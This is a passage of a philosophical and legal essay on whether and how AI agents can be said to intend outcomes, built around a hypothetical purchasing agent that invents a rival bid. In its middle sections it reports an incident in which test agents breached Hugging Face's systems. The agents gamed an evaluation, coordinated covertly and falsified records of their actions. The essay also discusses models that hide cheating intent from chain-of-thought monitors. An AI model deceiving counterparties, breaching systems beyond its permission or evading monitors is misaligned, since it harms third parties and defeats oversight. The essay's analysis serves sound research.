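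The name "intention-quotient" overstates what the quotient measures, because it ignores whether the outcome was an aim or a side effect. The order-form agent could score as high for deceiving the supplier as the agent that wanted a discount. Cano Córdoba (2025), whose doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* develops the method, claims only to find evidence of intent, since an agent acting at random might behave the same way by chance. Cano Córdoba also defines an agent as committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is still achievable but not yet assured. If the agent invents more details each time the supplier doubts the rival bid, that is better evidence of intent than a single message.

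The method also needs a realistic model of the world and the agent's full policy, meaning what it would do in every relevant state, so a record of the agent's conduct is not enough. The car's world had about 120,000 states, and the car could only brake, accelerate or coast. A negotiation in ordinary language has far more possible states, and an investigator would have to simplify it drastically before calculating anything.

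### A score for the whole system

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), Chiappetta and Mahari propose a Functional Intentionality Test, which rates a whole system instead of a single act. Evaluators give the system tasks that require planning, tool use and persistence after interruptions. They score it from 0 to 4 on each of five properties: purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being told to), temporal commitment (sticking to a plan over time) and coherence. The average score determines the system's level, also from 0 to 4, with level 3 starting at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. Higher levels call for more human oversight.

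Chiappetta and Mahari report no results from real systems. They give one hypothetical example, a program that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer, which they place at about 3.0 on their scale. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the scale, that human raters may disagree, and that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use.

The negotiating agent might score 4 for purpose, 3 each for foresight, volition and coherence, and 1 for temporal commitment because it forgets each negotiation. Its average of 2.8 would put it at level 2. If the firm gave it a lasting memory and its temporal commitment rose to 3, the average would be 3.2 and the agent would reach level 3, though the false bid would be no more deliberate than before. The higher level is reasonable for deciding how closely to supervise the agent, since one that remembers can carry out longer schemes,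 but it does not help decide whether the agent intended to deceive this supplier. The equal weights are doubtful even for supervision. A system with zero for foresight and top marks for everything else would also average 3.2, although a system that foresees nothing can hardly intend the consequences of what it does.

### What an instrumentalist can accept

The tests differ in what an investigator has to know or assume before using them.

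| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of behaviour, a model of the surroundings and a list of possible goals |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner; Ward and colleagues' main definition | An assumed utility function and the agent's beliefs about causes |
| Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition | Behaviour when the investigator changes the agent's situation |
| Ashton | The agent's own forecasts and, for direct intent, its aim |
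| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | The agent's full policy and a model of the surroundings |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | Ratings of behaviour on set tasks |

An instrumentalist can accept the tests by Orseau, Cano Córdoba and Chiappetta and their co-authors unchanged, because none of the tests requires an inner state that plays the role of a goal. She can also accept Ward's behavioural definition, as long as she counts predictions about how the agent would behave in changed situations.

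She can also accept a utility function, since she can treat it as one more predictive tool. But a test that starts from a utility function shows only what else the agent intended if it had the assumed goal, not whether it had that goal. We assumed that the agent cared only about money, and so concluded that it intended the supplier to believe something false. Had we assumed that it cared only about getting the form sent, we would have reached a different conclusion about the same message.

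Ashton hopes that investigators will be able to look inside an algorithm and find its forecast of what would happen, which is the kind of fact realists want. But some systems trained by trial and error learn which actions lead to reward without explicitly predicting any results. An instrumentalist could still say that such a system foresaw the supplier's false belief, if saying so helped to predict its behaviour. A realist would have to deny it unless something in the system represented the belief.

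Behavioural tests may still give a realist some of the evidence she wants. Ward and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt's result that an agent must encode an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it chooses nearly optimally under many changes to its situation. If the negotiating agent adapted its claims well to every change in what suppliers know and can check, that would be evidence that it represents how their beliefs affect the price. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes fairly close to this kind of adaptability, but say it is unclear how far language models in general have it.

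## What if two motives explain the same conduct equally well?

The supplier's lawyer goes through the negotiating agent's earlier deals and finds five more invented bids. She concludes that the agent lies to save money. The firm's engineer thinks it is just careless with facts, garbling figures and stating them confidently whether or not this helps the firm. Both explanations fit all five bids, but the lawyer's implies that the agent deceived the supplier on purpose, while the engineer's implies that it was reckless at worst.

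### Rounds where lying doesn't pay

A paying round is a round of bargaining in which a false claim could get the agent a better price. This definition lets us quantify the two accounts.

| Hypothesis | Chance of a false claim in a paying round | Chance of a false claim in any other round |
|---|---|---|
| A: it deceives when that pays | 90% | 10% |
| B: it is careless with facts | 90% | 90% |

The probability of five false claims in five paying rounds is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, under either hypothesis. Dividing one probability by the other gives a *likelihood ratio* of 1, so seeing these five deals, or five hundred more like them, shouldn't make anyone favor one hypothesis more than they did before.

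Now suppose the agent buys from a supplier whose prices never move, and makes no false claim. The probability of this is 0.9 on hypothesis A and 0.1 on hypothesis B, so the round favours A by 9 to 1. A second round with the same result makes it 81 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

If the lawyer and the engineer start from even odds, the probability of A is now 81/82, or almost 99 per cent. If they had started by thinking carelessness was nine times as likely as A, it would be 90 per cent.

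The lawyer could also learn more from the five deals she already has. A careless buyer should sometimes make mistakes that hurt the firm, such as citing a rival bid of $60,000 when the supplier is asking for $50,000. If half of all careless errors hurt the firm and deliberate lies never do, five false claims in the firm's favour support A over carelessness by 32 to 1.

None of these ratios rules out an unlisted explanation. The agent may have picked up a habit of mentioning competing quotes whenever people haggle. Nobody haggles over a fixed price list, so this hypothesis predicts the same 90 and 10 per cent as A. To separate the two, the lawyer needs a round where the supplier haggles but has promised to verify any rival quote, so that lying wouldn't work. The formal tests of intent also work by changing the circumstances, and they can separate any two motives that would lead to different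 conduct in some circumstances.

### One policy, many goals

Some motives lead to the same conduct everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, were studying programs that watch what a person does and infer what she wants, so that they can help her get it. People make systematic mistakes, so such a program has to work out two things together. One is the person's *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it. The other is her *planner*, the way she gets from those scores to actions, including all her biases. A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if

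p(R) = π.

The policy specifies what the agent would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so no further experiment on the agent's behaviour could teach the observer anything. Yet every possible reward function fits the policy when paired with the right planner, because a planner can produce that policy whatever the reward function is.

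Suppose the negotiating agent's whole policy is to bluff when a supplier can't check its story and to ask honestly when the supplier can. The table gives five readings of this policy. The scores in the first row are the average savings in dollars, assuming a bluff saves nothing if the supplier can check.

| What the agent wants | Bluff, he can't check | Ask, he can't check | Bluff, he can check | Ask, he can check | How it chooses |
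|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A low price | 7,200 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | Highest score |
| A high price | −7,200 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | Lowest score |
| To do exactly what it does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest score |
| To avoid exactly what it does | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest score |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows the policy whatever the scores |

All five readings predict a bluff when the supplier can't check and an honest request when he can. The agent that wants to do exactly what it does is Armstrong and Mindermann's fully rational case. It never makes a mistake, because the observer has counted whatever it does as what it wanted. Its anti-rational twin hates everything it does and unfailingly picks what it hates most. Any reading has a twin of this sort. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, then

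−p(−R) = p(R).

The motive we attribute to the agent matters for judging its guilt. If it wanted a low price, it bluffed to get the discount. If it wanted a high price, it got the discount by mistake, and if it wanted nothing, it acted without a purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't pick out the sensible reading, so we can't settle the matter by calling four of these readings contrived and preferring the simplest. They measure how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

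1. Given a planner and a reward function that fit, we get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no reading can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a few lines of code are enough to construct the fully rational reading, its anti-rational twin and the reading without goals. So these are about as simple as any reading can be.
3. To turn the sensible reading into its opposite, we only have to add two minus signs. So wanting a low price and wanting a high one come out almost equally simple.

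This assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible reading is very short. Counting a program's running time doesn't help either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect, though they haven't proved it, that the sensible reading of a person's behaviour is more complex than the contrived ones. It has to include exactly how her judgement goes wrong. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods varied with the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account of their biases would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reading that treats people as fully rational can leave out all these details.

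The reading without goals may be partly a trick of labelling, like calling an agent a device when its program still works out which message saves the most money. But this doesn't help us choose between readings that differ only by minus signs, because the same calculation fits an agent that seeks the largest saving and one that seeks the most negative loss.

### Brown, Jones and Ella

Perhaps the two explanations differ only in wording, and wanting a low price is the same thing as wanting a high price and perversely acting against that goal. Davidson thought of rival interpretations in roughly this way, much as 32° Fahrenheit and 0° Celsius are the same temperature.

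In "Real Patterns", Dennett rejects this comparison because rival interpretations can disagree about something that matters. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. The theories largely agree, and both predict her conduct well over many years. Sometimes only Brown is right and sometimes only Jones, with no pattern that would help either improve his theory. Each attributes his failures to noise. Brown then predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

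If she does, Dennett says, this doesn't necessarily show that Brown understood her better. Jones can call the act noise, just as Brown did when Ella ordered the lobster instead of the steak. Someone who examined Ella's brain in the last second would have predicted the act, but not by using the intentional stance. Dennett still thinks a theory can fail, as Jones's would if he had to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil. But two theories could both survive, and then her conduct would contain two equally real patterns, with no deeper fact about which one gives her real beliefs.

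Similarly, suppose Brown thinks the negotiating agent wants the lowest price, and Jones thinks it wants to finish the job as soon as possible. They bet on whether it will make a false claim in each of a thousand negotiations. Each is right 900 times, but they are wrong about different negotiations. A full list of the results takes 1,000 bits. Listing the 100 exceptions to either theory takes only about 465 bits, plus the space needed to state the theory. By Dennett's test, both patterns are real and neither is better.

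However, a third observer could do better than either of them by combining their theories. Brown and Jones agree in 800 negotiations and are always right when they do. For each of the other 200, she needs one bit to record which of them was right, so her description consists of the two theories plus 200 bits. Unless the second theory takes a lot of space to state, the best description is hers, which says that the agent wants both things. Some apparent ties between motives are probably cases of mixed motives. But she couldn't combine the theories if Brown held that the agent knew there was no rival bid and Jones held that it had mistaken the firm's target price for a rival bid.

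Dennett also mentions two people who agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors. He says the question of which person is right has no answer. This case comes closest to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because there too the competing interpretations predict the same behavior.

Defenders of the pattern reading can answer the objection that guilt can't depend on the interpreter, but only if one goal clearly fits an agent's record best. Dennett accepts that sometimes no goal does, and that an observer must then choose between patterns "on idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds".

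### Can a finding of guilt survive this?

People generally agree about what others want and when others have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions about rationality that they haven't learned from observation alone. One response is therefore to judge AI agents on the same assumptions. The intentional stance already presumes rationality, so it excludes the explanation that an agent wants a high price but pursues it by the worst available means.

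The presumption must allow for ordinary mistakes. If we assumed that agents never make mistakes, we would have to conclude that an agent that kept forgetting to claim a volume discount wanted to pay more. We have a good idea of which mistakes are ordinary for people, but we know much less about which are ordinary for a language model, which may draft a sound contract and then misread a date in it. This is why we should take the engineer's story more seriously than we would if a human buyer had invented six bids.

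The presumption is also a problem for instrumentalists, because predictive success can't justify it when all five readings in the table predict equally well. An instrumentalist could say that "it wants a low price" is the easiest reading to use, but then convenience would decide between a guilty reading and an innocent one. A better answer is that the presumption is part of what we mean by wanting. If a system always does whatever lowers the price, it makes no sense to say "it wants a high price". That seems right to methodical observers of any school, but it doesn't help with Brown and Jones, who both treat Ella as rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* attributes to Davidson the view that there will always be rival interpretations of a speaker's language and no objective criterion for choosing between them.

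Another response is to give the accused the benefit of the doubt. We would have to rule out unreasonable readings of the conduct first, or nobody could ever be guilty, because there is always a reading on which the accused wanted nothing. Even then, "doubt" is a slightly odd word if Dennett is right, because we usually doubt things that have an answer. A better rule would be to find an agent guilty only of what it did on every reasonable reading. Suppose Brown thinks the agent wanted a discount and Jones thinks it wanted to finish quickly. If both think it knew that no rival bid existed, we can find that it knowingly made a false statement. If Jones thinks it mistook the target price for a bid, we can't find even that.

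This rule seems fair, and its verdicts don't depend on who is interpreting. But some agents will escape blame for things that, under one good interpretation, they did on purpose. The rule is easier to accept for decisions about blame than for decisions about safety, since a firm can reasonably restrict an agent that might be a liar.

The remaining response is to examine how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob has been playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has her beaten. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure she followed, we would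 see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether her rule was to call when those chances were good or when they were bad.

The same could be true of the false bid. The agent may have expected the supplier to believe it and lower his price, or it may have wanted to wreck the deal and expected him to take offence. If researchers could find the agent's estimate of how the supplier would react, they could tell which motive it had. But the parts of a neural network aren't labelled, so they would first have to know that what they had found was such an estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading Alice's procedure only works if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really stands for that.

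A realist about goals will welcome such evidence. Dennett could say that it concerns the mechanism and doesn't refute a good interpretation of the conduct. But it would be strange to ignore the evidence when assigning blame. If we could learn whether Alice was trying to take Bob's money or to please him, we would want to know before deciding whether he had anything to complain about.

### What did the agents that broke into Hugging Face want?

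In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. To prove success, the agent submits a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had been given impossible tasks.

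The first explanation was that the agents wanted answers that would let them pass the evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been looking for such answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI had already said that they acted without malice and only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

A month later, three outside investigators gave a different explanation. Two were from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The investigators wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal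 answer keys.

The best evidence for this motive is that the agents went on to attack Hugging Face when they could already work out the flag for any of their tasks. They had found a way to do so within hours of setting up the board, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way. An agent that only wanted the flag had little reason to go on to Hugging Face, while an agent worried about the scorer had a good one. The two motives therefore predict different conduct here, a bit like in a round where lying brings no advantage.

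The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't enabled any check of this kind, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. Their conduct would baffle anyone who assumed they knew this. It makes sense only if we attribute the false belief to them along with the goal.

METR also had AI systems read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment and label the reason or reasons each agent gave.

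| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Wider interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

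At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the top two motives. When the AI system had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding or obtaining the scorer for around 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. A mix of the two therefore describes most of these agents better than either motive alone. The two are also hard to separate, because an agent might want the record of another attempt to see how the scorer graded it.

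METR's staff didn't have time to check the labels in detail and warned that some might be wrong. The records were so long that the staff had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something interesting.

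It can be hard to infer a motive from conduct. In one episode, an agent that had organised much of the cheating sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs it was supposed to attack. They found none, and the agent seemed to lose interest. But its record ends shortly afterwards, and METR notes that it may instead have run out of budget.

One of the investigators wrote about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy suggested that perhaps the system was only trying very hard to complete its task, and found communication and concealment useful for that. This simpler motive fits a lot of what happened, but some agents set up tools that would send information to the others only after their own runs had ended. One reasoned that it would never see the result and that doing it would be altruistic.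 Other apparent sacrifices are weaker evidence of altruism, since some of the agents that risked their own tasks believed they had already failed. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, according to one researcher, so some may have taken requests on the board as instructions.

The other published reports give little independent support for METR's view of the motive. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the same joint report. OpenAI wrote its own, partly informed by the joint investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their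 assigned tasks", which is true whether they were after answers or the scorer. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour behind it had emerged more than two months earlier. A habit that old might explain part of what the agents did in July without any new motive.

For most purposes of blame, it may not matter which motive was stronger. METR found good evidence against the suggestion in Fortune's July article that the agents might not have considered their work cheating, although it ran this check on only 10 to 30 records at a time. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. So on any reasonable reading, an agent often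 knew it was going beyond its permission, whether it wanted the scorer's code or a worked solution. Reasonable readings differ on whether it meant to do damage. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

That shows what many of the agents knew, if we can trust what they wrote. It leaves open whether they were blameworthy, since they may lack moral competence, and what legal liability OpenAI might have.

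### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Almost everything METR concluded about motives came from the agents' *chains of thought*, the text that a model writes to itself while working on a task. This text may leave out what actually caused the model's behavior, even though it looks like better evidence of motive than a human suspect's private diary because the agents wrote it as they acted.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. If the negotiating agent's reasoning never mentions deceiving the supplier, that is weak evidence that it didn't intend to.

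An explicit plan to deceive is better evidence. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. It often wrote openly in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat. When they penalised it during training for writing such things, it learned to hide the intention and still cheated a good deal. So a chain of thought reveals less about intent if the developer has trained the model to make its reasoning look good.

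By that standard, the Hugging Face agents' reasoning is fairly good evidence. METR reports that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. The agents also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, though they worked hard to disguise their actions. At least 20 per cent expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in falsifying small parts of it, mostly in obvious tests. METR isn't sure why they didn't disguise their reasoning too, though one agent wondered whether anyone was logging its thoughts. Investigators normally trust what a suspect did more than what he said about it, but here some of the agents had tampered with the record of their actions and apparently not with their reasoning.

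The agents' text was terse and full of their own jargon, and the investigators weren't sure what some of it meant. The text also can't show that an agent would have behaved differently without the motive it wrote down.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes plans to monitor chains of thought more closely. This should catch more bad intentions, as long as OpenAI doesn't also train its models to hide them.

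An instrumentalist can treat an agent's written reasoning as more of its behavior, without claiming to have looked inside the agent. If "it wants to understand the scorer" predicts both what the agent writes and what it does next, that attribution has a better record than if it predicted only one of them. A realist needs the reasoning to have helped cause the act. It may well have, since a language model reads its earlier text as it generates more, but Chen's experiment shows that the written reasoning can leave out other causes.

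Changing the agents' situation would be a better test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Neither question was within the scope of the July investigation. OpenAI had also shut down the research model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents, so METR couldn't question it. Researchers could run a similar model in a sealed simulation, give the agents a full description of the scorer, and see whether they still went looking for other companies' data. Stopping would support METR's account of the motive, while carrying on would make the earlier story about stealing answers more plausible.

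## Does the law need intent to be a fact about the AI agent?

A court hearing the supplier's complaint must decide from the emails, the contract and sworn testimony from the firm's staff, without a sealed simulation to run. Courts have always judged people's intentions on this sort of evidence. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) conclude that legal intent was never simply a description of anyone's inner states. They call it "a normative tool for allocating responsibility", which judges use to decide which promises bind, whom to punish and who should carry a risk. On this view, a court should ask whether treating the false bid as intentional serves the purpose of the legal rule in question, and needn't ask whether the negotiating agent really intended to deceive.

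Some of their evidence comes from contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia landowner signed a paper agreeing to sell his farm, then said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because a reasonable buyer would have taken him seriously. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, quotes the rule behind the decision, which is that courts treat people as intending whatever a reasonable observer would take their words and conduct to mean. American statutes also let "electronic agents" form binding contracts that no human has reviewed. So the firm can't get out of its $42,000 contract on the grounds that nobody there read the emails.

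The main criminal case Gervais and Nay cite is *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette took spent bomb casings from a government bombing range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court held that theft of government property requires criminal intent. Gervais and Nay emphasise that, according to the Court, juries ordinarily infer such intent from the circumstances.

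Companies have no minds, but courts convict them of crimes that require knowledge or intent. Sometimes a court treats one employee's state of mind as the company's, and sometimes it pools what several employees know. Suppose a bank must report any customer who withdraws more than $10,000 in a day. A customer withdraws $6,000 from one cashier and $5,000 from another on the same day. Each cashier knows about only one withdrawal, and only a third employee knows the reporting rule. A court that pools their knowledge can find that the bank knew it had to file a report, even though no single employee knew this.

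### Inferring an intention and imputing one

These cases don't all support the same conclusion. When a court infers an intention, it concludes that someone actually had it, and further evidence might show that to be wrong. A court can also impute an intention, which means applying a rule that treats the person as having had it, whatever he had in mind. *Lucy v. Zehmer* is a case of imputation, because Zehmer would have lost even if he had proved beyond doubt that he was joking, as long as he had hidden the joke well.

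*Morissette* is about inferring intent, and it is rather awkward for Gervais and Nay. The trial judge ruled that taking the casings itself implied intent, so he refused to let the jury consider Morissette's belief about them. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because of that ruling. If criminal intent were only a tool for allocating responsibility, it would be hard to explain why his actual belief mattered so much.

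Corporate cases are mixed evidence on whether the law needs intent to be a fact about the AI agent. A court imputes knowledge to the bank, but it assembles that knowledge from what the cashiers actually knew. When a court holds a company guilty through an employee, it transfers an intention that the employee actually had. If an AI agent has no intentions of its own, the court would have to impute an intention to the agent before imputing it to the firm.

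Imputed intent also differs from a goal that an observer attributes in order to predict behaviour. Anyone who predicted Zehmer's behaviour from the intention the court imputed to him would have expected him to hand over the farm, but he refused. The court's attribution was useful because it protected the buyer, who had relied on Zehmer's signature. Instrumentalists therefore can't cite such cases as proof that predictive success is enough for legal intent, though they can accept the rules without changing their view of what goals are.

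The philosophical dispute returns when a jury infers intent from conduct, because the jury assumes that the conduct is evidence of something. For a realist, that something is a state of the agent. On the pattern reading, it is the goal that best fits the agent's conduct across many deals. A strict instrumentalist holds that there is nothing beyond the conduct for the jury to discover.

### Fifty servers and a hundred licences

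Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents show the signs from which courts infer intent in people, such as persistence and changes of plan. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server that checks who is using it. The test environment obstructed the work with missing software components, file-permission errors, network port conflicts and corrupted settings. Across fifty trials, these failures came in random order and varied in severity.

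The agent almost never just repeated a command that had failed. It tried other approaches, and sometimes switched to a different programming language. In some trials it gave up, but it never swapped the task for a different one. In several of those trials, it had still written complete code that the damaged environment couldn't run.

Zero changes of goal in fifty trials is less impressive than it sounds. If the agent really changes its goal in a proportion p of such trials, the chance of seeing no changes in fifty is

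(1 − p)^50.

This falls to 5 per cent only when p reaches about 0.058, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. At that rate, a firm that runs a thousand such tasks would see nearly sixty changes of goal. Gervais and Nay also report that the agent succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure struck at once, and they suggest that this forced it to start afresh instead of tinkering. They may be right, but they split only fifty trials among several levels of severity, so the pattern could also be chance.

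An agent that keeps working towards the same result by new routes is easier to describe by a goal than by a list of reflexes. But this goal was the task in its instructions. The experiment didn't test whether an agent intends the harm it does while pursuing its goal, which is what a court would want to know about the false bid.

The other experiment is much closer to the supplier's case. Two agents negotiated a software licence in a hundred sessions with varying starting conditions. The buyer's instructions were to minimise cost, stay flexible and secure access to the source code, while the seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Every session ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds. The agents opened with extreme offers and claimed budget ceilings and cost limits that were not in their instructions, though nobody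 had suggested either tactic.

Gervais and Nay call this misrepresentation "consistent" but don't report how many sessions it occurred in. An invented budget is also harder to interpret than an invented rival. An agent without a budget may make one up because buyers normally have one, much as an actor fills in details about a character. One way to check is for the agent's own principal to ask it what the budget is. If the agent tells its principal that there isn't one but gives the seller a figure, it is fitting its claims to the audience.

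Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran both experiments and made the preliminary evaluation, with minimal human steering. Gervais and Nay treat this as further evidence of how much such systems do by themselves. It is also a reason for caution, because an AI system made the first judgment about whether an agent had changed its goal or only its method. METR had similar trouble when it relied on a model to read the Hugging Face agents' records.

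### Five factors and a human principal

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional:

1. *Autonomy and initiative*: how far the agent chose its own means without human control.
2. *Goal persistence*: whether it kept to an objective and adapted when something got in the way.
3. *Inducement of reliance*: whether its design predictably leads people to trust it.
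4. *Opacity*: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did.
5. *Deployment context*: whether it works in a high-risk field such as finance or healthcare, or deals with vulnerable people.

The negotiating agent scores high on the first factor, since nobody told it to bluff. The supplier also had reason to rely on what looked like an ordinary business email. The last factor counts for less, because the supplier is a business and can protect itself. Gervais and Nay give no weights or threshold, so two judges could easily apply the list to the same email and disagree.

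Only the first two factors look like evidence of a goal. Opacity doesn't make an agent's actions any more intentional, so it would be a strange sign of intent if intent were a fact about the agent. It does make sense as a reason for shifting responsibility, because the firm and the developer control the records. If they can't explain the false bid, it seems unfair for the supplier to lose for lack of proof. Shifting responsibility would also give companies a reason to keep good logs.

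Gervais and Nay accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in tort, the law of civil wrongs, but not in criminal law. This would be a serious problem for a theory of what people deserve, but it is much less serious for a theory of who should pay.

On their account, the party that pays is always a human or a company run by humans. They distinguish an agent's legal *status*, the *attribution* of its conduct, and *governance*, which includes liability rules, regulation and insurance. An agent's email can count as the firm's misrepresentation even if the agent has no legal status. Agency law already treats human employees' conduct this way. A principal who delegates discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it, and is generally liable for false statements the agent makes within the scope of its authority. The instruction "Buy as cheaply as you can" is a broad mandate, so it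 increases the firm's exposure to liability.

They reject finding the machine itself guilty because they think punishment requires someone whom others can meaningfully blame and sanction. In their view, an AI system can't be punished, deterred or shamed, and its developer or deployer would end up paying any fine. They want criminal courts to examine the decision to deploy it. A firm that knows its agents invent budgets and rivals, and deploys them without safeguards, may be reckless. A firm that chooses not to test them so that it won't find out may be wilfully blind, which courts often treat as equivalent to knowledge.

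But recklessness requires someone to have actually been aware of the risk. So even on their account, criminal law still needs a fact about somebody's mind, though it concerns the people who deployed the agent rather than the agent itself.

Their approach also requires a principal whom a court can find. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the Hindu idol and the river, have operated for two thousand years through human officeholders whom courts can question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that position. In the supplier's case, a court can find the principal because the firm's name is on the contract.

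### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reach a similar result from a different premise. They hold that present AI programs don't have intentions as humans do. If liability depended on intention, companies might escape liability by using a program in place of a person.

Ayres and Balkin borrow two remedies from existing law. A court can ascribe intent to the program by presuming that it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. A court can also apply an *objective standard* to the people behind the program, asking whether they took reasonable care in designing, training and using it, regardless of what they intended. If someone asks a chatbot for a list of a man's crimes and it makes some up, Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a possibly defective product rather than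 as a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers had taken reasonable steps to prevent such answers.

Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that machines have no intentions and that responsibility must always lead back to a human. That description exaggerates their disagreement, because both pairs would sometimes treat a program as if it had intentions, and both hold humans liable. They differ mainly in how much the agent's own conduct matters. Gervais and Nay use the agent's persistence and initiative to help decide whether its act counts as intentional, while Ayres and Balkin look at how risky the program was and what its makers and users did about the risk.

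Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states largely to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in online-threat cases to show that the speaker understood the threatening nature of his words, partly because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of making a mistake. These reasons don't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

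That is true, but the people who would pay damages can be frightened. Where a human speaker would be liable only for purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would hold the company behind a program to the stricter standard of reasonable care. A nervous developer might then block a lot of harmless output. Ayres and Balkin think a negligence rule is flexible enough to avoid this. They may be right about defamation and copyright, the two areas they work through, but punishing people for carelessness where the law now requires purpose would be a much bigger change.

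Their presumption about foreseeable consequences is also very broad. To support ascribing intent, they cite a rule from the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of tort law, but that rule covers only results that someone knows are certain or substantially certain. A manufacturer can foresee that one of its self-driving cars will eventually hit somebody, but it would be strange to say the car intended to hit them.

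This breadth helps the supplier. Under the presumption, it doesn't matter whether his lawyer or the firm's engineer is right about the agent's motive, because anyone could foresee that a made-up bid would mislead him.

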